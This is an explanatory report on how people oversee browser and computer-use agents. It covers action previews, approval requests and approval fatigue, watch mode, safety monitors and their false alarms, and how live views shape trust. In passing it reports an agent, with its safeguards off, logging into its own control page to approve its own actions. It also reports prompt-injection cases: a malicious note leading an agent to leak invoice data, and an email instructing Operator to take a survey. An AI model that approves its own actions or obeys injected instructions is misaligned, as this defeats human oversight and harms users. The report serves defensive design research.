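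Li and colleagues tested whether human preferences could improve such repairs. They collected 1,130 comparisons of written recovery plans and trained a small model on them to choose the best of ten plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5. People then compared the complete recoveries. The researchers estimated that people would prefer the system with the trained model to Claude alone 67 percent of the time. For a system that chose plans using a written list of criteria, the estimate was 61 percent against Claude alone.

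These percentages show which repair people preferred, and a preferred repair may still leave much of the harm in place. When two people compared the same plans, they agreed on which was better only slightly more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible, and that the prospect of recovery could weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

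In BackBench, the agent also starts out knowing that something has gone wrong, but in ordinary use someone or something has to discover this first. A live viewer might notice the spreadsheet in the wrong channel within a minute, when few people had opened it. Someone who reviewed the result that evening would find the mistake after most of the company could have read it. A live view can therefore reduce harm that grows over time, even when the user is too late to stop the action. An automatic alert when a sensitive file goes to a public channel could do the same without anyone watching.

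## Does it help to show the next action before it happens?

Showing the next action can help, mainly when the agent waits for an answer and the user can tell what the action will do. Many previews don't meet those conditions. An outline around a button may disappear before the user has read the label, and people who have to approve many steps in a row often stop reading the requests. In one test with 1,053 people, 86 percent approved a clearly dangerous command.

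An action preview shows the agent's next action before the agent carries it out. Without one, the user may not learn which button the agent has chosen until the page reacts to the click.

### From a marked button to a question

Previews take five main forms. They differ in what the user sees and, more importantly, in what the agent does if the user doesn't respond.

| Form | What the user sees | How long they have | If they do nothing |
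|---|---|---|---|
| Marked target | An outline or pointer on the button the agent will click | Until the click, possibly only a moment | The agent clicks |
| Text to be typed | The words, before they go into the field | Until the agent starts typing | The agent types them |
| Short delay | The action and a stop button | A fixed number of seconds | The agent acts |
| Approval of each step | A request before every action | As long as they need | The agent waits |
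| Confirmation of consequential steps | A request before actions such as paying or sending | As long as they need | The agent waits |

Designers can combine these forms. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, animates the agent's upcoming browser actions and also asks for approval of some of them.

The first three forms help only if the user is watching. If the user has turned to their email, the agent carries on as if they had agreed. With the last two, the agent waits for the user, so the groceries may arrive a day late, but the agent won't have paid for the wrong ones in the user's absence.

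Asking the user to approve every action takes a lot of their time, so designers need rules for when to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting a file or making a purchase. It also suggests more scrutiny when an action affects other people, costs a lot or is new to the agent in that setting.

### Operator's questions

OpenAI's policy for Operator classed tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse it. Operator was supposed to ask the user before actions such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and to refuse some tasks, such as buying shares.

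OpenAI published two examples of these questions. In one, Operator had drafted an email requesting a password reset and asked whether to send it. In the other, it had selected all the emails under a label for GitHub notifications and asked whether to delete them. The second question didn't include the number of emails, so the user had to look at the page to see that two were selected.

In January 2025, OpenAI tested whether Operator asked for confirmation when it should, using 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked in 92 percent of the cases that called for confirmation. If a task had five risky actions, and the agent had an independent 92 percent chance of asking about each, it would ask about all five only 66 percent of the time.

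Recall barely changed in OpenAI's next product, ChatGPT agent. In July 2025, OpenAI reported 91.0 percent for it, compared with 90.8 and 92.1 percent for two versions of Operator. OpenAI believed the 91 percent understated recall, because it found that the test had wrongly counted many cases as failures. Recall was higher for the most serious actions, at 100 percent for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9 percent for high-stakes messages.

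OpenAI didn't report how often the agents asked unnecessarily, and an agent that asked about every click would have perfect recall. These figures also don't measure whether users gave the right answer when asked.

### Claude's three settings

Users of Claude in Chrome can choose how often it asks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings.

| Setting | When Claude asks | What else checks the action |
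|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Before each action (newer side panel), or for a whole plan and then for sensitive actions (older panel) | Fixed limits on what Claude may do |
| Automatically approve | When needed, for example after its safety check has blocked an action | Claude's safety check, plus the fixed limits |
| Skip all approvals | Almost never | Only the fixed limits |

Automatic approval is the default in the newer panel. If the safety check keeps blocking Claude, the panel goes back to requiring the user's approval for each step. Anthropic still advises users to supervise closely, or to switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

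Suppose the user chooses manual approval for the grocery order. When Claude first asks to act on the shop's site, the user can allow that one action, allow all actions on the site, or refuse. Allowing all actions removes most later questions, but Claude would still ask before downloading a file, granting an authorization or entering potentially sensitive information.

Claude also won't pay for the groceries. The guide prohibits purchases in every mode, along with creating accounts and permanently deleting files or emails. The user has to complete the checkout, which protects them better than a confirmation they might approve without reading, but means Claude can't finish the job.

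The guide is less clear about the "skip" setting. It describes this as a setting in which Claude doesn't pause to ask, but also lists actions that need permission in every mode. Sending an email isn't on that list. A user who allows everything on a webmail site so that Claude can find a receipt might therefore also be allowing it to send messages, unless the site is one where Claude always needs approval.

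### Magentic-UI's guards

Magentic-UI asks for the user's approval before taking an action it classes as irreversible. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it needs approval, while scrolling never is, so the agent goes ahead without asking. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a separate language model assesses each click. Users can also make the agent ask before every action.

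The middle category is the hardest, because clicks make up much of a browser agent's work and the same kind of click can open a menu or place an order. The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI on the aquarium and pizza tasks disagreed about which actions should need approval. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to the cart. Two wanted more approval requests than necessary, in case the agent left out an important one. Four specifically wanted to approve payments.

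Four participants also wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting. A plain "no" doesn't tell the agent what was wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for another way after a refusal. This helps if the user objected to the method, but not if they objected to the goal.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, including web pages with hidden instructions. None worked with the normal safeguards on, but this wasn't due to the guards alone. The system also ran in isolation, and its browser had no saved logins. With the safeguards off, the researchers got the agent to log into its own control page and approve its own actions, so the approval step no longer protected the user.

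### What will the click do?

A marker shows where the agent will click but not what the click will do. A "Continue" button on a checkout page might open an order summary or charge the user's card. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive.

Text requests can be just as uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that read "Allow this action?" without any context, which leaves users to guess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. (The two groups must overlap.) One such command ran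 a setup script, so approving it meant approving whatever the script contained.

Even a complete description of the next action can fail to reveal a problem that began in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note gets the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

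Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, with 20 in each group. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
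| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version told the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The user could open the log entries that statement was based on.

People became more cautious as the requests gave more information, but they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the stated consequence. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the 95 percent interval for this effect ran from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more.

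A stated consequence can also be wrong or incomplete, because it depends on software that tracks what the agent has done. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89 percent of violations. Even when the stated consequences were correct, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Better requests take longer to read, which is another reason to ask for approval less often. Forty approvals at 16 seconds each would add about 11 minutes to the grocery order, while a single detailed confirmation before payment would add about half a minute. People would probably approve routine clicks faster than that, but only because they would read less of each request.

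### The page may change before the click

A preview relies on the agent's last screenshot, so it can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In a color-matching game described by Su and colleagues, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so the click would have landed on orange. A person who saw a preview marker on the cyan square would have had no reason to object.

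Their system, NightWatch, uses a small AI model to catch such changes. Just before a click, the model compares the area around the target in the agent's screenshot with the same area on the current screen. It estimates whether the same element is still there, whether something now covers it, and whether it has changed in a way that matters. If the estimated probability of a problem is at least 80 percent, the software discards the click and the agent looks again. In the game, the model put the probability that the square had moved at 97 percent, and the agent's next click was correct.

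The check worked well on 49 web tasks with changing pages. The target had changed before 3.6 percent of the agent's targeted actions with the full system, and before 15.9 percent when the researchers removed only this check.

NightWatch also reduced outdated actions on 100 ordinary desktop tasks, from 17.4 to 8.3 percent of steps. But the check discarded only about three actions across the 100 tasks, so it can't explain most of that reduction. The system also interrupts the agent's reasoning when the screen changes and tells the agent to look again as soon as the screen has settled. The instruction to look again probably accounted for most of the improvement.

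Comparing screens pixel by pixel is a poor substitute for NightWatch. On the web tasks, the agent succeeded 33.3 percent of the time with a pixel-based check, 39.5 percent with no check and 44.2 percent with NightWatch. The pixel check couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong. These success rates varied by four or five points between runs, so the ranking is less certain than the fall in changed targets. NightWatch can't help much when a page changes faster than the agent can produce an action.

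Asking a person for approval makes the problem worse because it lengthens the gap between the agent looking at the page and acting on it. Hossain and colleagues' participants took around 16 to 39 seconds to decide, far longer than the usual gap. A ticket price could rise while the user is reading the request. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if its details change. That is easier for an email, which has a definite recipient and attachment, than for a click at a position on the screen, where the software would also have to check that the page still offers the same thing at the same price.

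### Do people read the requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention. Planting a dangerous request to see whether people approve it is a better test of this than Claude Code's overall approval rate.

Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

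People did worse the more requests they had already seen. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They may have grown tired, or they may have learned to expect harmless requests, as people do when they search for rare targets. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach a fiftieth request.

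The test probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own affairs, since the testers had none of their own files at risk. They were also reviewing commands, which are harder to read than a request to buy milk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to explain why it was making automatic checks the default. Still, the difference is large, and even the early figure of 17 percent is low.

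Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, refusing 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the short description. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had reason to expect trouble. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast is consistent with rare dangers being easier to miss.

Security warnings have had the same problem for years. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and that people accepted consent boxes out of habit when the boxes looked familiar. They also cite evidence that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design, so people don't inevitably ignore warnings.

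Too many requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews five commercial agents, found that the only alternative they offered was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

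### Would fewer requests lead to better decisions?

Fewer requests would probably lead to better decisions, as long as the removed ones were harmless. If one request in 200 is wrong and software removes nine in ten of the harmless ones, about one in 20 of the rest will be wrong. By the rough estimate in the earlier signal detection table, that change raises the share of errors caught from 5 to 32 percent.

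The software would also remove some requests that the user should have seen. If it kept 92 percent of the harmful ones, as Operator does, the user would catch about 29 percent of all errors, still nearly six times as many as before. This assumes that users adjust to the new rate as the model predicts, but real people seem to adjust less.

Data from real use are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of the number of requests. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode asks less often, but it also blocks dangerous actions itself, and users chose which mode to use. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to show everyone the same dangerous request, but place it among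 many harmless requests for some people and few for others.

An agent can also ask for approval less often by reusing the user's earlier answers. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that permission granted in advance may not suit a later situation. For example, permission to buy milk from the usual online shop shouldn't cover buying a case of wine there.

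### What people want before a risky step

In a study from Apple, people wanted the agent to stop before steps with real consequences and otherwise work without interrupting them. For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to use a web agent to book holiday accommodation or shop online. A researcher in another room secretly played the agent, deliberately making some mistakes and taking some risky steps.

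Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they couldn't cancel. One wanted it to log in and add a payment method without interrupting, then ask just before the final click. Another expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had proved reliable, but to hesitate over larger sums. Participants also wanted the agent to ask before starting a voice call with customer service.

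Familiarity with the task also mattered, along with money and reversibility. One participant would want an agent to go step by step when registering a bus card, even though little was at stake, because they had never done it before. A fixed list of risky actions can't account for this unless the agent knows which websites and tasks are new to the user.

Participants also saw the limits of a stop button. One called it "definitely not enough" for a user who isn't watching the whole time.

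The study recorded these preferences but didn't measure whether the requests people wanted would have helped them catch mistakes. All 20 participants worked at a large technology company and already knew something about computer-use agents. Still, they and the Magentic-UI users broadly agreed that an agent should ask before payments but not before every step.

### A marker or a message?

No published study appears to have compared previews on the page with text confirmations. Cheng and colleagues only list both as ways to show the next step. Hossain and colleagues compared different requests, none of which marked a live page. The participant who missed the four croissants had switched off the markers, but one case isn't enough to tell whether they would have prevented the mistake.

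A fair comparison between a text confirmation and a marker would give people the same time to respond to each. Otherwise, the text confirmation could do better only because the agent waits for an answer, while the marker disappears after a second.

A marker on the page and a written message would probably catch different errors. If the grocery agent is about to add almond milk by mistake, a marker on the button beside the carton makes the error easy to see. At checkout, a marker on "Place order" reveals almost nothing, but a message could include the total, the delivery date and a warning that the shop may substitute other products.

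## Can software make people look at the right moment?

Software can require people to stay at the screen, but it can't easily tell whether they are paying attention. It can also let them leave and call them back when something looks dangerous, which takes much less of their time and probably leads them to stop more errors. But dangerous steps are so rare that most alarms are false even when the monitor is accurate, and people who get many false alarms may respond slowly, ignore them or switch the alarm off.

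### Watch mode on Gmail

OpenAI built watch mode into Operator for websites where a mistake could do more harm than usual. Its example was email, where the agent might share sensitive information by accident. Going by OpenAI's system card, a task in Gmail would run roughly like this:

1. Operator opens mail.google.com, which the product recognizes as a sensitive site.
2. Operator works normally while the user is active and stays on the page.
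3. The user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and Operator pauses.
4. A warning appears with the site's name. It explains that the site handles sensitive data and that the user has to monitor it for the task to resume.
5. The user chooses "Keep paused" or "Monitor task".

The pause has some value even if the user never reads the page, because the agent can't send an email while the user is away. It also gives the user a chance to notice an attack. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions, and judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning. Watch mode covered that one, and a separate monitor caught it too.

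Watch mode measures presence, which is only a rough sign of attention. The system card doesn't define inactivity. If mouse movements count as activity, a user could read messages on a phone and still register as active by nudging the mouse now and then. Someone who sat still and read every line might register as inactive.

### From Operator to the cloud browser

ChatGPT agent kept watch mode but changed how it worked. According to OpenAI's system card, watch mode came on when the agent was in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the ChatGPT conversation. Watch mode applied only to the visual browser, so an agent reading email through a connector apparently wouldn't have triggered it.

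OpenAI listed watch mode as a safeguard against prompt injection, model mistakes and harmful requests. It seems unlikely to do much about harmful requests, since the user making them would willingly watch. At most, it might stop that user from leaving many harmful tasks to run at once.

Atlas required the user to keep the agent's tab active. In Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI's "Agent Mode" surf the web for us*, a reporter asked Atlas to collect contact details from a week of emails, and a warning on the Gmail page read "Sensitive: ChatGPT will only work while you view the tab." The reporter had wanted to do other things online in the meantime, so the warning "kind of ruined the point".

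Watch mode didn't always appear where a user might expect it. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) describes trying GitHub and an online bank the day after Atlas launched. Neither seemed to trigger watch mode, and Atlas kept going after Willison switched to another application. OpenAI may not have put those sites on its list, or the check may have counted a tab as active even when another window covered it.

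OpenAI's guide to the current cloud browser doesn't mention watch mode, which would hardly suit a product whose tasks continue after the user turns off their phone. The nearest equivalent is that ChatGPT asks permission before opening a new website. Users can turn this off by allowing all sites, though OpenAI advises against it. Once the agent is on an approved site, nobody has to be present until it asks for something.

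Developers using OpenAI's earlier computer-use model through Microsoft had to build their own watch mode. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* tells them to make sure someone is actively monitoring the agent on sensitive sites, for example by collecting data on whether the user is viewing the page. But the guide's sample program handles every safety warning by asking "Do you want to proceed? (y/n)", so a developer who copied it would replace continuous supervision with a single question.

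### What drivers learn from reminders

Willison compared watch mode to a car that makes drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Researchers have studied how drivers respond to such checks over time, and the results are not encouraging.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. To check this, the car sensed whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. If not, it showed a reminder on the central display, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and turned off Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

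Over 12,161 miles, the drivers received 3,858 reminders. Only 72 went beyond the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
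| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers had learned how to satisfy the check. They prevented more reminders from escalating but also triggered more of them. Around first-stage reminders, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving. In 126 cases, a driver stopped the reminder with a knee or another part of the body. About half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who were already following the rules, with a hand on the wheel.

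The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the study with MIT. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), its president, David Harkey, concluded that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

The study doesn't show that reminders are useless. It had no group that drove without them, and it recorded drivers' behavior only during reminders and in the ten seconds before and after. It also didn't test whether drivers noticed hazards.

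### Looking at the danger and still crashing

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested 106 drivers' responses to a hazard in a set of test-track experiments. Drivers supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes, and then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object.

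Those drivers could see the object but did not understand in time that they had to act. In a separate analysis of 76 drivers in this kind of test, a hands-on-wheel rule made no difference to how they responded. Only drivers with high trust in the car crashed.

There is good evidence that attention checks get people to comply, but little evidence that they improve detection. Looking is still necessary, and more drivers might have crashed without the reminders. A browser user may have more time than a driver, because a wrong address can stay in a draft for half a minute. But the user could make the same mistake as the drivers, by looking straight at the address and assuming the agent had chosen correctly.

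*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting errors, which would test attention more directly. But a product that did this would be deliberately giving people false alarms, and users who had paid to save time might not tolerate many.

### Monitors that call the user back

A monitor is software that checks the agent's work and can pause the agent so that a person can look. Unlike a person, whose attention drops after half an hour, it keeps checking in the same way.

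Operator had a monitor that examined the screen for prompt injection and paused the task if it detected a possible attack. In OpenAI's example, the user sees a warning beside a Gmail inbox containing an email with instructions for Operator to take a survey. The user can let the task proceed or keep it paused.

The monitor caught 76 of the 77 attacks from OpenAI's security tests. The one it missed was a borderline case that hadn't worked on Operator. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about one in 300. If a grocery order took 40 screens and the flags were evenly spread, the user would get a false alarm about once every seven orders.

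The 99 percent figure may be too high for new kinds of attack. After testers discovered some in one session, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its detection rate from 79 to 99 percent within a day. Before the update, the monitor had missed about a fifth of the attacks in the test.

ChatGPT's cloud browser uses a second model to check for phishing before showing the user a sign-in request. This check needn't add interruptions, because the task has to pause for the password anyway. The user still decides whether to trust the site. OpenAI's guide gives no error rates for the second model. A user who knows about the check might also inspect the web address less carefully.

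According to Microsoft, companies can use its Copilot Studio to build agents that email a designated reviewer when they need confirmation or more information. The task stays paused until the reviewer types an answer, or "Yes" or "No", and selects "Submit". If nobody replies before the deadline in the email, the task stops. A reviewer who misses the email can therefore delay the work, but won't approve a mistake by default.

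The AI model decides when to make these requests, so they have the same weakness as the confirmations that browser agents request. Microsoft warns that the model may ask unnecessarily or fail to ask when it should, and that companies shouldn't rely on the requests as a fail-safe. The feature is still in preview.

A monitor can also signal trouble without interrupting the user. Sidekick, a research prototype by Chang and colleagues, keeps a small window on top of the user's other work. An AI model compares screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether it had the intended result. The window turns yellow after four failures in a row and orange after seven. After nine, it turns red and Sidekick pauses the agent.

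Sidekick is good at showing that an agent is stuck, but it would be poor at alerting people to a single serious mistake. If the agent sent one email to the wrong person, the window would stay green even if the model detected the error. A monitor for irreversible actions has to respond to the first sign of danger, which makes false alarms harder to avoid.

### Ten false alarms for every real one

Suppose one step in 1,000 is dangerous. A monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous steps and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 steps, there are:

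- 100 dangerous steps, of which the monitor flags 95
- 99,900 safe steps, of which the monitor flags 999

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 9 percent. In general,

share of alerts that are real = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of steps that are dangerous, h is the share of dangerous steps that the monitor flags, and f is the share of safe steps it flags.

Even if the software caught every dangerous step, still only 9 percent of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 49 percent. Safe steps are so much more common than dangerous ones that a small error rate among them affects the share more than almost anything else.

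The same problem affects OpenAI's published figure of 90 percent precision, which means that nine in ten flags were real attacks in a test containing 77 attacks. If one in 10,000 screens in everyday use contained an attack, and the monitor wrongly flagged harmless screens at the rate OpenAI measured, about 3 percent of its flags would be real attacks.

Security teams already work with odds like these. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. False alarms are a milder problem for software that predicts when users will want to step in, but they still made up most of Gemini's flags in the CowCorpus test.

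### Would a less sensitive monitor be safer?

A monitor that misses more dangerous steps can still lead to fewer accidents if people take its alerts more seriously. The signal detection model described earlier can be used to estimate roughly when this happens. The table assumes that the user judges steps equally well in every row (d′ = 2), chooses the best criterion for the share of alerts that are real, and judges each step independently of the monitor. It also assumes that one step in 1,000 is dangerous.

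| Monitor | Alerts per 1,000 steps | Alerts that are real | Danger stopped if a miss costs the same as a needless stop | Danger stopped if a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the user watches every step | None | None | 0.7% | 10% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 10.9 | 9% | 41% | 79% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.8 | 44% | 65% | 78% |

Either monitor is much better than having the user watch every step, even though most of the alerts are false. When a miss and a needless stop are equally bad, the user stops more danger with the less sensitive monitor. If a miss is ten times as bad, the two monitors are about equal, and if it is worse than that, the more sensitive one is better. But this assumes users respond to the eleventh alert as carefully as the first.

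*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because of approval fatigue, the safest number of approval requests is lower than the maximum. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget for how much of the user's attention they can use in a task. It also accounts for the effort each interruption takes, since ten yes-or-no questions may take less effort than one request to compare three contracts.

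### Crying wolf

Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest problem because they fear missing a real one. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can reduce people's trust, so they respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

In the worst case, false alarms lead people to turn the alarm off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes a fishing boat that flooded off the coast of Scotland in April 2016. The crew had turned off its flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them. Three of the crew drowned. A browser user can do something similar by choosing a setting that allows every website.

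The effect of false alarms isn't always clear. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looking for road hazards ignored the warnings whether or not they were highly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings with similar frequency even though the false-alarm rates differed. In another simulator study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned not to depend on the system coped better when it missed a hazard. People who trust a good monitor may also stop looking for the dangers it misses.

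An alert can also be correct but useless. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, where nothing is wrong, from nuisance alarms, where the alert doesn't suit the situation. For example, a user who is already reading a suspicious email doesn't need a loud warning to look at it. Eye tracking could let the software stay quiet in such cases, but the user would have to accept a camera.

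### What should the alert show?

A person who answers an alert may have been doing something else for ten minutes. They need to know where to look, and an alert can direct them to the wrong place. During first-stage reminders in the Tesla study, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77 to 56 percent, while the share spent looking at the display rose from 12 to 32 percent. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) found a similar shift from the road to the instruments when a car asked 30 drivers to take over on public roads.

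*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* suggests that a warning may need to guide a driver's attention to a specific place, because knowing there is a hazard isn't always enough. For a browser agent, that could mean marking the suspicious email or unexpected recipient on the page.

Some real alerts are much vaguer. The example in Microsoft's developer guide warns of "instructions that may cause your application to perform malicious or unauthorized actions" and asks the user to acknowledge this. It doesn't quote the instructions or explain what the agent was about to do. If a developer passed on only this text, the user would have to search the page for the instructions, which the browser might not display.

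Copilot Studio's emails include the question, the agent's name and a link to its current activity. Microsoft's list of the emails' main contents doesn't include a screenshot, so a reviewer may have to follow the link to see the page. They could also type "Yes" in the email without looking at the page.

Sidekick gives people more help when they return. It pauses the agent and plays a summary of what has happened, with narration matched to screenshots of the agent's actions. Chang and colleagues tested it with 30 people who did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. With Sidekick, they performed better overall than with text updates in a chat or a small window, and the extra help didn't disrupt their arithmetic. The experiment compared whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the colored window. Watching a summary is also a slow way to get the answer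 to a simple question.

For Operator's suspicious email, a useful alert could read: "An email from an unknown sender contains an instruction to open a survey. You only asked the agent to check your inbox. The agent has not opened the link. The task will stay paused until you answer." The suspicious passage should appear below, marked as text from the email, so that the user doesn't mistake the attacker's words for the product's advice. A passage hidden in the page's code isn't visible in the live view, so the alert has to show it.

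The user also needs a better choice than continuing or abandoning the task. When a link looks suspicious, OpenAI advises people not to open it and to ask the model for another source or a summary. An alert could offer such an alternative as a button. In the email example, the user could choose "Ignore this email and check the rest", and the agent would skip the survey and finish checking the inbox.

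## How does a live view affect trust and blame?

A live view can make people think better of an agent's work without improving it. It can also make a user look responsible for an error they had little chance of stopping. No published study appears to have tested how a browser agent's live view affects trust, so the evidence comes from travel sites, chatbots and a spreadsheet agent. The argument about blame comes from accidents with reactors, aircraft and cars.

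### A travel site that shows its searching

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments on visible work. In the first, 266 people searched for a flight on a simulated travel site. Some got their results at once. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

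People who saw the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for people who saw only the bar. In the second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one, then chose between them. After a 60-second wait, 63 percent preferred the slow site if it had shown its search, but only 23 percent did if it had shown just a bar.

Buell and Norton argue that when people see a service's effort, they feel grateful and value the service more in return. In the third experiment, ratings of effort and gratitude accounted for the link between seeing the search and valuing the service. Reading about the work had less effect than watching it. People who saw a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait valued the service less than people who watched the search, even though they believed it had searched more sites.

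The amount of real work seemed to matter little. In the fourth experiment, searching 36 sites instead of three did not significantly change the ratings, although showing the search had a clear benefit only with 36 sites.

Visible effort lowered ratings when the result was poor. In the last experiment, a simulated dating site presented a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photo. When people waited 15 seconds, showing them the search raised the average rating from 3.05 to 4.06 if the photo was attractive, but lowered it from 3.23 to 2.47 if it was unattractive. This effect offers some protection against undeserved trust, but only if people can tell that the result is bad. If an agent opens a working account but leaves a data-sharing box ticked, the user sees a success and may give the agent extra credit for its effort.

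Unlike the travel site's smooth animation, a live view also shows an agent's clumsy work, which could easily lower trust. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* thought an agent controlling the browser was far slower than searching for themselves, and one wondered whether hiding the log would speed the agent up.

In restaurants, making work visible can also improve the product. Buell, Kim and Tsay, in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, report that letting customers and cooks see each other contributed to a 17.3 percent rise in customer-reported quality and cut throughput times by 13.2 percent. A browser agent normally cannot see its user, so there is little reason to expect it to work better when watched.

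### Chatbots and a spreadsheet agent

The largest test with AI used compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers. In spring 2026, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. New answers appeared gradually over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored ones took 0.3 seconds. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports on 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms. The same texts won 57 percent of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared almost at once. Voters were also more likely to call the faster version superficial or incorrect.

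Chen and colleagues found no evidence that waiting alone helped, since answers that unfolded more slowly because of congestion didn't win detectably more often. This fits the idea that people reward work they can see, but unfolding text may also be easier to read, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The visitors also watched the answer itself, whereas a live view shows the steps that lead to a result.

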